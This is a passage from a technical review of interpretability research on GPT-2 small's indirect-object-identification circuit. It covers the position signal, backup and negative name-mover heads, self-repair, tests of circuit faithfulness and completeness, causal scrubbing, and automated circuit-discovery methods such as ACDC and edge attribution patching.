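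Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found the position signal in the model's weights. They used singular value decomposition to split each S-inhibition head's OV matrix into 64 parts, each of which writes along a single direction in the residual stream. In head 8.6, one part matched the QK matrix of name mover 9.9 far better than the rest, scoring five standard deviations above the average. Deleting the best-matching part of one head generally reduced 9.9's preference for attending to the right name by 7–14%, but had little effect for head 7.3.

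They then replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one such direction, so the prompt could not affect what the head wrote. A positive multiple made name mover 9.9 avoid whichever name came second, and a negative multiple made it avoid whichever came first. This is strong evidence for a position signal independent of the names. Merullo and colleagues also patched these directions between matched prompts, which removed 97.5% of the logit difference and changed the preferred name in 35% of cases. They took the directions from the weights instead of training them to produce the effect, so the dispute over trained directions matters less here.

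### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so information about the first "John" must already be at that position. Wang and colleagues looked for its source by path-patching earlier heads into the S-inhibition heads' values. Four heads had a significant effect, and they formed two pairs with different attention patterns.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. To check whether the heads also do this outside the task, the researchers gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Both heads were among the three that attended most strongly from a token to its earlier copy. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend instead to "went", the word after the first "John", as an induction head would. On the random sequences, they were among the five heads with the strongest induction attention and among the twenty that most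 raised the logit of the correct next token.

If heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, their keys at "went" should depend on previous-token heads. Path patching into those keys identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, the two strongest previous-token heads on random tokens. Another form of induction works through the queries, but patching into the queries had no significant effect.

Patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys revealed three more heads, with less clear attention patterns. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend to "went", but 5.8 does so weakly and 5.9 also attends to words before the name. Head 0.10 attends to the first "John" and to words in between. It failed the random-token test, but in web text it attends to the earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name. Wang and colleagues called these three heads "fuzzy" and suggested that they amplify the position signal. Heads 0.1 and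 3.0 also affected the keys, but in the opposite direction to their effect on the values, so a single head can push the model both towards and away from the correct answer.

Another patching experiment linked the duplicate-token and induction heads to the position signal. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts with altered positions, which lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Outputs from prompts with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect, so the token signal must come from somewhere else. The S-inhibition heads probably read the name directly from the residual stream at the second "John".

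In 2022, it was unclear exactly what the position signal encodes. Wang and colleagues lengthened the start of the prompts without changing the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name, and inserted the resulting S-inhibition outputs into the original run. The logit difference hardly changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. They concluded that the signal did not depend on absolute position and guessed that it encoded the distance between the two occurrences.

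That guess was wrong, at least for the induction layers. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) split the output of the attention heads in layer 5 into features and removed them one at a time. Removing any of three features noticeably affected the logit difference. All three were active on repeated names, and they differed in whether the name had appeared earlier before or after the word "and".

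To test this without relying on the features, Kissane and colleagues patched the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the name. The replacement prompts had different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences. They matched the originals only in whether the repeated name stood before or after "and". The patched model kept 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting these outputs to zero counts as 0%. When the researchers instead changed only "and" to "alongside", the model kept 43%.

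The result explains why the longer openings made no difference in 2022, because they kept each name on the same side of "and". It also fits the findings of Merullo and colleagues, since the first name always precedes "and" in these prompts and the second always follows it. The 43% that survives "alongside" suggests that either "and" is not the whole signal or the model partly treats "alongside" as a substitute. In both cases, much of the position signal depends on "and", which appears between the names in all 15 templates.

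### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablating all three name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensate. Wang and colleagues found these heads by repeating the path-patching search on the ablated model. Heads that had made small positive contributions became the main contributors. The negative name movers became less negative, and the contribution of one of them, head 10.7, became positive.

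The researchers labelled eight of these heads backup name movers. They chose, somewhat arbitrarily, the heads that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other class. In the intact model, only four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second.

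Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training and so favours networks that still work when some of their parts fail. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as a request for the sport a named athlete plays. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer as a result, and late MLP layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, reduced it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

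Dropout is therefore not necessary for this kind of compensation, which researchers call self-repair. It may still contribute in GPT-2 small, which McGrath and colleagues did not test. They also conjectured that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favours redundancy, as dropout does, but they had no evidence for this.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair after ablating single heads rather than whole layers, using ordinary training text rather than factual prompts. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete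 and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

Part of the effect needs no backup component at all. Layer normalisation divides the final stream by a scale $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the scale falls to some smaller value $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer, with $\Delta\text{DE}$ for the change in its direct effect, Rushing and Nanda derive

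$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 rather than −0.5, so rescaling alone repairs more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. They also traced some repair to small sets of MLP neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is removed.

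Rescaling can explain little of what happens in the IOI circuit. It multiplies the logit difference, which starts at only about 3.6, so a 2% change adds about 0.07. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the three name movers cut the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the normalisation scale fixed, the backup heads' importance still grew by about 80% as much as it did when the scale could change.

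They also showed that the backup heads help compensate for the missing name movers. After the name movers were removed, freezing the eight backup heads at their original outputs removed a further 0.57 of the logit difference. To test whether any similar damage would trigger the same response, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the output about as much. Removing those sets did not activate the backup heads, so the response depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

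The original eight heads account for only part of the repair. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much more their removal mattered once the name movers were gone. Freezing the top eight heads in that ranking caused a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the original eight.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that it may be wrong to think of these heads as backups. They hypothesise that several heads can respond to the same cue that a name is due, and that the earliest ones usually move the name, which removes the cue for the later ones. This would explain why the backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, and why they start doing so on IOI prompts when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have such replacements, so the hypothesis can't describe every head.

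### What the negative heads respond to

The negative name movers also account for much of the self-repair. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that one of them, head 10.7, lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict if that token has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers raise the logit of "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers that logit, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression and found that it describes most of what the head does in ordinary text.

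On an IOI prompt, the copied word happens to be the right answer. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, though not enough to change the model's choice. Without the name movers, there is less to suppress, so the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and lower its logit less. This keeps the logit difference from falling as far as it otherwise would.

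To measure how much this matters, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution before and after ablating the name movers. If $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the two contributions of head $c$, that head's share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

The two negative heads together accounted for 39%. Unlike the negative heads, backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are writing it, and they raise the logit of the names they attend to. They also respond to a different cue. When the researchers removed only the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" from the name movers' output, most backup heads barely changed. Something else in that output must suppress them, and McDougall and colleagues did not identify it.

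The negative heads also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has lowered a word's logit, head 11.10 has less left to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more.

It is not settled why training produces such heads. One idea is that they hedge the model's predictions. In support of this, McDougall and colleagues found that removing 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. But that would also happen if the heads formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers. The heads may also offset GPT-2's tendency to predict the current word again, which arises because the model uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output. This can't be the full explanation, because weaker copy suppression also appears in models that use separate matrices.

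Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found another kind of cancellation in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, with nothing ablated. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern does not explain its negative heads.

### What the account leaves open

The circuit consists entirely of attention heads, but the heads can't do the task alone. Wang and colleagues found that ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, while ablating any other single MLP layer had little effect. The first layer's importance may have little to do with IOI, since McDougall and colleagues treat that layer as part of how the model encodes each token. But ablating all the later layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model needs them in some combination that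 single ablations don't show. Path patching doesn't identify that combination either, because it lets a head's influence pass through MLP layers without recording what they do to it.

Wang and colleagues also left out the final layer normalisation when they measured how strongly a head writes towards a name. They tried several ways of including it, which were complicated but gave similar results. The later work on self-repair shows that normalisation can matter when researchers remove heads.

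It is also unclear why the S-inhibition heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and not to "Mary". These heads are crucial to the account because they connect the detection of a repeated name to the choice of the other one. Yet Wang and colleagues found no earlier head with a significant direct effect on the S-inhibition heads' queries. In the keys, they found only the fuzzy heads and the reversed effects of 0.1 and 3.0.

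Induction heads normally help predict that a repeated word will be followed by the same word as before, which here would be "went". In this circuit, later heads instead use their output as a position signal. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how, but the discovery about "and" suggests a simple explanation. The word after the first "John" is "went" in "Mary and John went" but "and" in "John and Mary went". An induction head that attends to that word would therefore pick up different information in the two orders, without having to encode a position.

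## How a circuit is tested: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The patching experiments examined a few heads at a time while the rest of the model kept running, so they don't show that the 26 heads can do the task together, or that no others matter. To test this, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the behaviour remained.

For a circuit $C$, let $C(X)$ be the model's output on prompt $X$ when every head outside $C$ is mean-ablated, and let $f$ be the logit difference. The circuit's performance is the average over prompts,

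$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[f(C(X);X)\big].$$

The whole model $M$ scores $F(M) = 3.56$.

### Three criteria

A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model, meaning that the gap between their scores, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, is small. For the IOI circuit the gap is 0.46, which is 13% of the whole model's score of 3.56. The circuit therefore achieves 87% of the model's score, as reported above.

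A circuit can have a small gap and still omit components the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model with two identical, separate chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, joined by OR. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one chain works and 0 when neither does. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ will measure a gap of zero despite having missed $C_2$.

Completeness rules this out by requiring the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

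$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the proposed circuit is $C_1$ and we remove all of it, nothing remains of the circuit and its logit difference is 0. The model still has $C_2$ and scores 3, so the incompleteness score is 3. Faithfulness is the special case in which $K$ is empty.

The whole model is trivially faithful and complete, so a third criterion, minimality, excludes unnecessary parts. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

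$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ allows for redundancy. If the circuit contains both chains of the toy model, removing one component of $C_1$ changes nothing as long as $C_2$ works. But once $C_2$ is gone, removing that component lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0.

Minimality is much easier to satisfy than completeness, because completeness must hold for every choice of $K$, while minimality requires only one suitable $K$ for each head.

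### How the IOI circuit scored

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test completeness only on a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores. They then searched for bad cases by building $K$ one head at a time, choosing from ten random candidates at each step to make the score as large as possible. This greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. (The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.)

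The circuit is therefore incomplete, but what it lacks is unclear. One set from the greedy search consists of a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous-token heads. Most of the other sets similarly mix classes of heads, and the researchers could not interpret them.

Every head met the minimality criterion, some only barely. Removing head 7.9 after the other three S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Removing backup head 9.0 after the set of heads chosen for its test lowers it only from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the original difference. The criterion counts a change in either direction. Removing name mover 9.6 after the other two name movers, 9.9 and 10.0, raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. This increase counts in favour of including 9.6, although removing a head that writes the right answer would be expected to lower the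 difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit with half as many heads. It contains the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads, but no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

Faithfulness therefore can't settle which heads belong in a circuit, and anyone who relied on it alone would have preferred the 13 heads. The negative name movers lower the logit difference, so adding them can worsen a circuit's faithfulness score if the circuit still lacks whatever offsets them in the full model.

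When heads were removed at random or by class, the model performed much better than what was left of the naive circuit, while the full circuit's performance stayed close to the model's. Under the greedy search, however, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

### Averages and single prompts

The faithfulness gap compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. In the following invented example, the circuit is wrong by 2 on both prompts:

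| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 3 | 300% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 175% |

The faithfulness gap is zero, and dividing one average by the other gives 100%. Yet the circuit favours the right name more strongly on the prompt where the model favours it less. Averaging the percentages for the two prompts instead gives 175%, because the second percentage has a small denominator.

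The order of averaging matters for the real circuit too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the IOI circuit scores substantially higher if one computes a percentage for each prompt and then averages the percentages. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning as much as 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. The outliers are weak evidence about the circuit, because such extreme values can arise when the model itself barely prefers either name, but the spread in the middle half is harder to dismiss.

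Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which published circuits do worst. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities $p_M$ and the circuit's, $p_C$:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p_M(v)\,\log\frac{p_M(v)}{p_C(v)}.$$

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and is never negative, so errors can't cancel. To run a circuit, the researchers replaced the activations on all edges outside it with activations from a second prompt.

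They tested the IOI circuit and two others. The greater-than circuit completes a range of years with a later year. The docstring circuit, from a four-layer attention-only model, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each circuit, they sampled a million pairs of prompts in two ways. In matched pairs, the second prompt differed only in the information relevant to the task, as in the original studies. In free pairs, it could also differ in other details, such as the place and the object in an IOI sentence.

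| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: maximum | Free: mean | Free: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing by arguing that the proposed IOI mechanism doesn't depend on the place or the object. But KL divergence compares predictions across the whole vocabulary, whereas Wang and colleagues set out to explain only the choice between two names. In eight of the ten worst free pairs, the circuit's top prediction was "them". The circuit failed to reproduce the model in those cases, but this doesn't show that it picks the wrong name.

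The failures on matched pairs are more damaging. In all ten of the worst cases listed, the model predicts the right name and the circuit predicts the giver's name. For example, when Stephen and Jacob are at the house and Jacob gives a necklace, the model predicts "Stephen" and the circuit predicts "Jacob". The replacement activations may have contributed, since the second prompt contained the giver's name in three of the ten cases, including this one. Failures this bad are also rare, as 99% of matched pairs have a divergence below 2.49.

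The researchers noticed that many of the worst IOI prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The evidence for this is weak, because the prompts used only eight different objects and a basketball appears in four of the ten worst free pairs. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst free pairs shared a single replacement prompt, which pushed the circuit towards that prompt's parameter names. The greater-than circuit held up well, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst free pairs.

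### Scores that depend on the ablation

Researchers who test a circuit have to make several choices about how to remove the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six:

- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to put in place of the original activations
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it in a counterfactual one
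- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

They then kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test. Replacing activations with ones from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes. Ignoring the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified also lowered the scores. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised them. On a copying task, however, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a strict edge-level test can lower accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For the IOI circuit, the median score was well above 100% when the test used averages, edges and the specified positions, the combination closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed.

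The score even depended on how many prompts went into each average. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more. It was also higher when the giver came first in the opening clause ("John and Mary … John") than when the recipient did.

Results for other circuits also depended on which activations were used as replacements. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B recalls whether a named athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with ones from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, its accuracy fell to 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Accuracy was far higher when they used average activations instead. The replacement prompt always favoured a wrong sport, so the circuit had to overcome a misleading signal as well as recall the fact. The researchers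 who found the circuit had only wanted to locate where recall happens, so the result doesn't refute their claim.

Some of these differences arise because the methods answer different questions. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions. Setting that edge to zero breaks the program, so by that test the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with one from another prompt has no effect, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so by that test it doesn't belong. The right answer depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Likewise, zero ablation suits a researcher studying how GPT-2 small predicts that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits one studying only how it picks the name.

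Neither the size of the reference set nor the order of averaging corresponds to a question about the model. If either changes the score, the precision of a figure such as 87% means little.

### Testing circuits as statistical hypotheses

How close to the model does a circuit have to be? Wang and colleagues set no threshold. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into three strict statistical tests:

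- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the model about as often as the model outscores the circuit. They allowed a true rate between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To see what irrelevant edges do, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the new edges.

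Tests of equivalence, independence and minimality were applied to two compiled transformers with known circuits and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. The known circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit of a two-layer model passed independence and minimality but failed equivalence. The IOI and greater-than circuits, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three.

The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, the best result among the four discovered circuits, and the greater-than circuit did so on 7%. Scores after removing the IOI circuit were still related to the model's scores ($p = 0.01$), so some task information remained outside the circuit. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's edges could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness did not decline smoothly as edges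 were removed, which Shi and colleagues attribute to interactions such as those involving the negative name movers.

The equivalence test is strict in some cases and lenient in others because it counts how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much. A circuit that is very slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails completely, while the circuit in the two-prompt example above would pass, since it wins once and loses once. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data show no clear discrepancy, but a weak test can miss a real one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. Failures are therefore more informative than passes, but they show only that the circuits are imperfect, which Wang and colleagues had already found.

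### Causal scrubbing

None of these tests checks what the heads compute. Researchers could identify all the right heads but misdescribe what they do, and the circuit's faithfulness would be the same. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues did their work, presents a method that also tests the description.

The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph of simple calculations and states which part of the model performs each one. The test then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right:

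1. Choose a reference input and start from the model's output.
2. For each component that feeds into the current one and that the hypothesis treats as important, choose a random input on which the hypothesised calculation has the same result as on the reference input.
3. For everything else that feeds into it, use activations from an unrelated random input.
4. Treat the input chosen in step 2 as the new reference for that component, and repeat the procedure until reaching the model's input.
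5. Average the model's performance over many such runs and compare it with normal performance.

Suppose a model classifies lists of three numbers, and we hypothesise that component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, and D computes whether at least one of these is true. Component C and the third number don't matter under this hypothesis. On the list (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since the first number is greater than 3 in both. We can't use (8, 0, 4) for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C can take its activation from any list. If performance drops when we make all the permitted replacements together, some part of the hypothesis is wrong. The later path-patching test of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues is a simpler version that requires only a claim about which paths matter.

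*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes tests of the standard account of induction heads on a two-layer attention-only model, using text in which induction is often helpful. Replacing the heads' output with their output on unrelated text raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.160 to 0.213. The standard account recovered only 35% of this difference, and it also did badly in a later test by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Tested separately, its claims about the heads' values, keys and queries recovered 90%, 79% and 51%, so the errors compounded when all three were tested together. A revised hypothesis, which allowed the heads to compare the last three tokens and use more of the first layer's output, recovered 91%. A more specific version of it recovered 86%.

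A vaguer hypothesis permits fewer replacements, so it tends to score higher. Redwood Research found the same with a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two partial accounts of its mechanism recovered 88% and 84% of performance, while the combined account recovered only 72%. Even at 72%, the loss was 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 from always predicting the overall proportion of balanced sequences. The percentage is high despite this because the scale sets 0% at the loss from randomly shuffled labels, which is very high because the model is confident.

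Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of both *Causal Scrubbing* and the IOI paper, later wrote that the method gave "mediocre results for IOI". Shlegeris said that such negative results had led the team to abandon interpretability research, and suggested that others rarely use the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Shlegeris also said he was confused about how to interpret the percentages.

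Causal scrubbing can also be too lenient. A hypothesis that leaves out the negative name movers may score well because the test removes their harmful effect on the answer. The test also cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. On the IOI templates, for example, it could not have shown whether the position signal depends on "and" or on the order of the names.

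### Comparisons with random and rival circuits

Shi and colleagues defend the published circuits despite the failed tests. They argue that a faithfulness score means little without a reference point, and that the discovered circuits are far from random. For comparison, they built 100 random circuits at each of several sizes by adding random paths from input to output. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing it also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size.

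The first result is good evidence that the search found edges the task depends on, but it is an easier test to pass than it appears. Suppose a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with 90% probability. It will keep all 50 only about 0.5% of the time, so even a very large random circuit will almost always lack something important. A circuit can therefore outperform random circuits even if it misses parts of the mechanism, includes unnecessary edges or comes with a mistaken account of what its heads do.

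The result on damage is weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues removed components by replacing their activations with ones from counterfactual prompts, and found that removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. They concluded that damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

Comparing against random circuits also gives little evidence about whether a different, carefully chosen circuit would do as well, because random sampling is very unlikely to produce a good one. Wang and colleagues' naive circuit is a more demanding comparison. It beat the full circuit on faithfulness and roughly tied with it under the greedy search, so the evidence for the full circuit comes from the random and class-wise knockouts. One of the classes was the name movers, and the researchers had originally found the backup heads by knocking those out.

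## Analysis by hand compared with automated search

Researchers working by hand can choose each experiment based on the results of the last one. Wang and colleagues, for example, looked for backup heads because removing the name mover heads had so little effect. A fixed procedure would not have included that step.

Researchers working by hand can also give each head a role. A search that returns a list of heads would include 9.9 and 8.6 without showing that 9.9 copies names and 8.6 steers 9.9's attention. Some independent evidence suggests that such roles reflect real similarities between heads. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) swapped weights between pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, since a swap should matter little if two heads do the same job. They summarised the results with a silhouette score,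 which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when heads resemble their own group more than other groups. The published IOI groups scored 0.21, against −0.28 for random groups. The published groups in a GPT-2 medium circuit for naming the colours of objects scored only 0.02, though random groups again scored −0.28.

Haklay and colleagues note that analysing a circuit by hand has typically taken several researchers and a lot of time. It also leaves much to the analyst's judgement, such as the 2% cutoff for backup heads. Even the size of the IOI circuit varies between papers. Haklay and colleagues use 18 heads in six groups, which matches the original circuit without its eight backup heads. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reports 15 heads from path patching by hand.

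The labels given to heads can be doubtful too. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but Haklay and colleagues found that, on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

Replication is also difficult. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that reruns the code of interpretability projects, and tested it on 10 projects by people and 20 by AI agents. More than 90% of the 30 failed at least one reproducibility check. One of the human-written projects lacked the code for some of its reported experiments. People doing the same checks often needed more than three hours for each human-written project.

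### Pruning one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, along with prompts and a metric. They then decide how finely to divide the model, and finally patch repeatedly to remove the parts that the behaviour doesn't need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step.

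ACDC starts with the full graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each node it tries the incoming edges one by one, replacing an edge's activation with its value on the counterfactual prompt. If $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, ACDC permanently removes edge $e$ when

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Otherwise the edge stays. Every test takes another run of the model, so GPT-2 small needs about 32,000 of them.

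ACDC removes edges permanently, so the order in which it tests them can matter. If two edges are redundant with each other, ACDC discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues report one experiment in which the order did affect the result.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand, and these covered all five types of component in the published circuit. Its results on IOI were less complete. It missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its metric, and found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds. A search for components that support the right answer removes heads that oppose it, but a researcher who sees the score rise without those heads can investigate why.

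ACDC's results also depended on the replacement activations. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly when it used counterfactual activations.

### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch instead of running it. Let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of one activation $a$, and let $a'$ be that activation's value on the counterfactual prompt. The first-order approximation is

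$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)^{\mathsf T}\, \nabla M(a).$$

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in $a$. One backward pass computes it for every component, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score the whole graph.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied attribution patching to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. It matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

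That success is puzzling, because EAP's scores were poor estimates of the effects of actual patching. On the docstring task, the estimated and actual effects had an $R^2$ of only 0.27, and EAP typically overestimated an edge's effect by about a factor of two. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the result, so Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC. EAP also can't use KL divergence from the unpatched model as its metric, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero before any patch, which makes every gradient zero.

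A similar problem arises when a component's effect has levelled off. In an invented example, $M(a)$ equals $a$ up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. If $a = 3$ and $a' = 0$, the patch lowers the metric by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two values. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the formula for an edge. For a single activation, with the sign convention used above, it becomes

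$$(a' - a)^{\mathsf T}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla M\!\left(a' + \tfrac{k}{m}(a - a')\right).$$

With $m = 5$, the points in the example are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimate is $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. Using more points brings the estimate closer to the true value of −1. One version of EAP-IG blends the two prompts' input embeddings and runs the model on each blend. Another blends activations layer by layer, which takes more computation.

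Syed and colleagues judged EAP by its overlap with hand-found circuits, but overlap does not reliably show whether a circuit works. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the hand-found IOI nodes had a faithfulness of 0%, while the equivalent circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%. EAP failed on a subject–verb agreement task, probably because it left out one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP layer. The hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard, as Conmy and colleagues acknowledge.

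### Correcting the gradient estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied where the error comes from. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, the true effect minus the estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

The first term measures how much the gradient changes along the patch. Zhang and Wang found that this change depends mainly on how the rest of the network responds, rather than on the component's own nonlinear function. Across three models, the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, far worse than making no correction.

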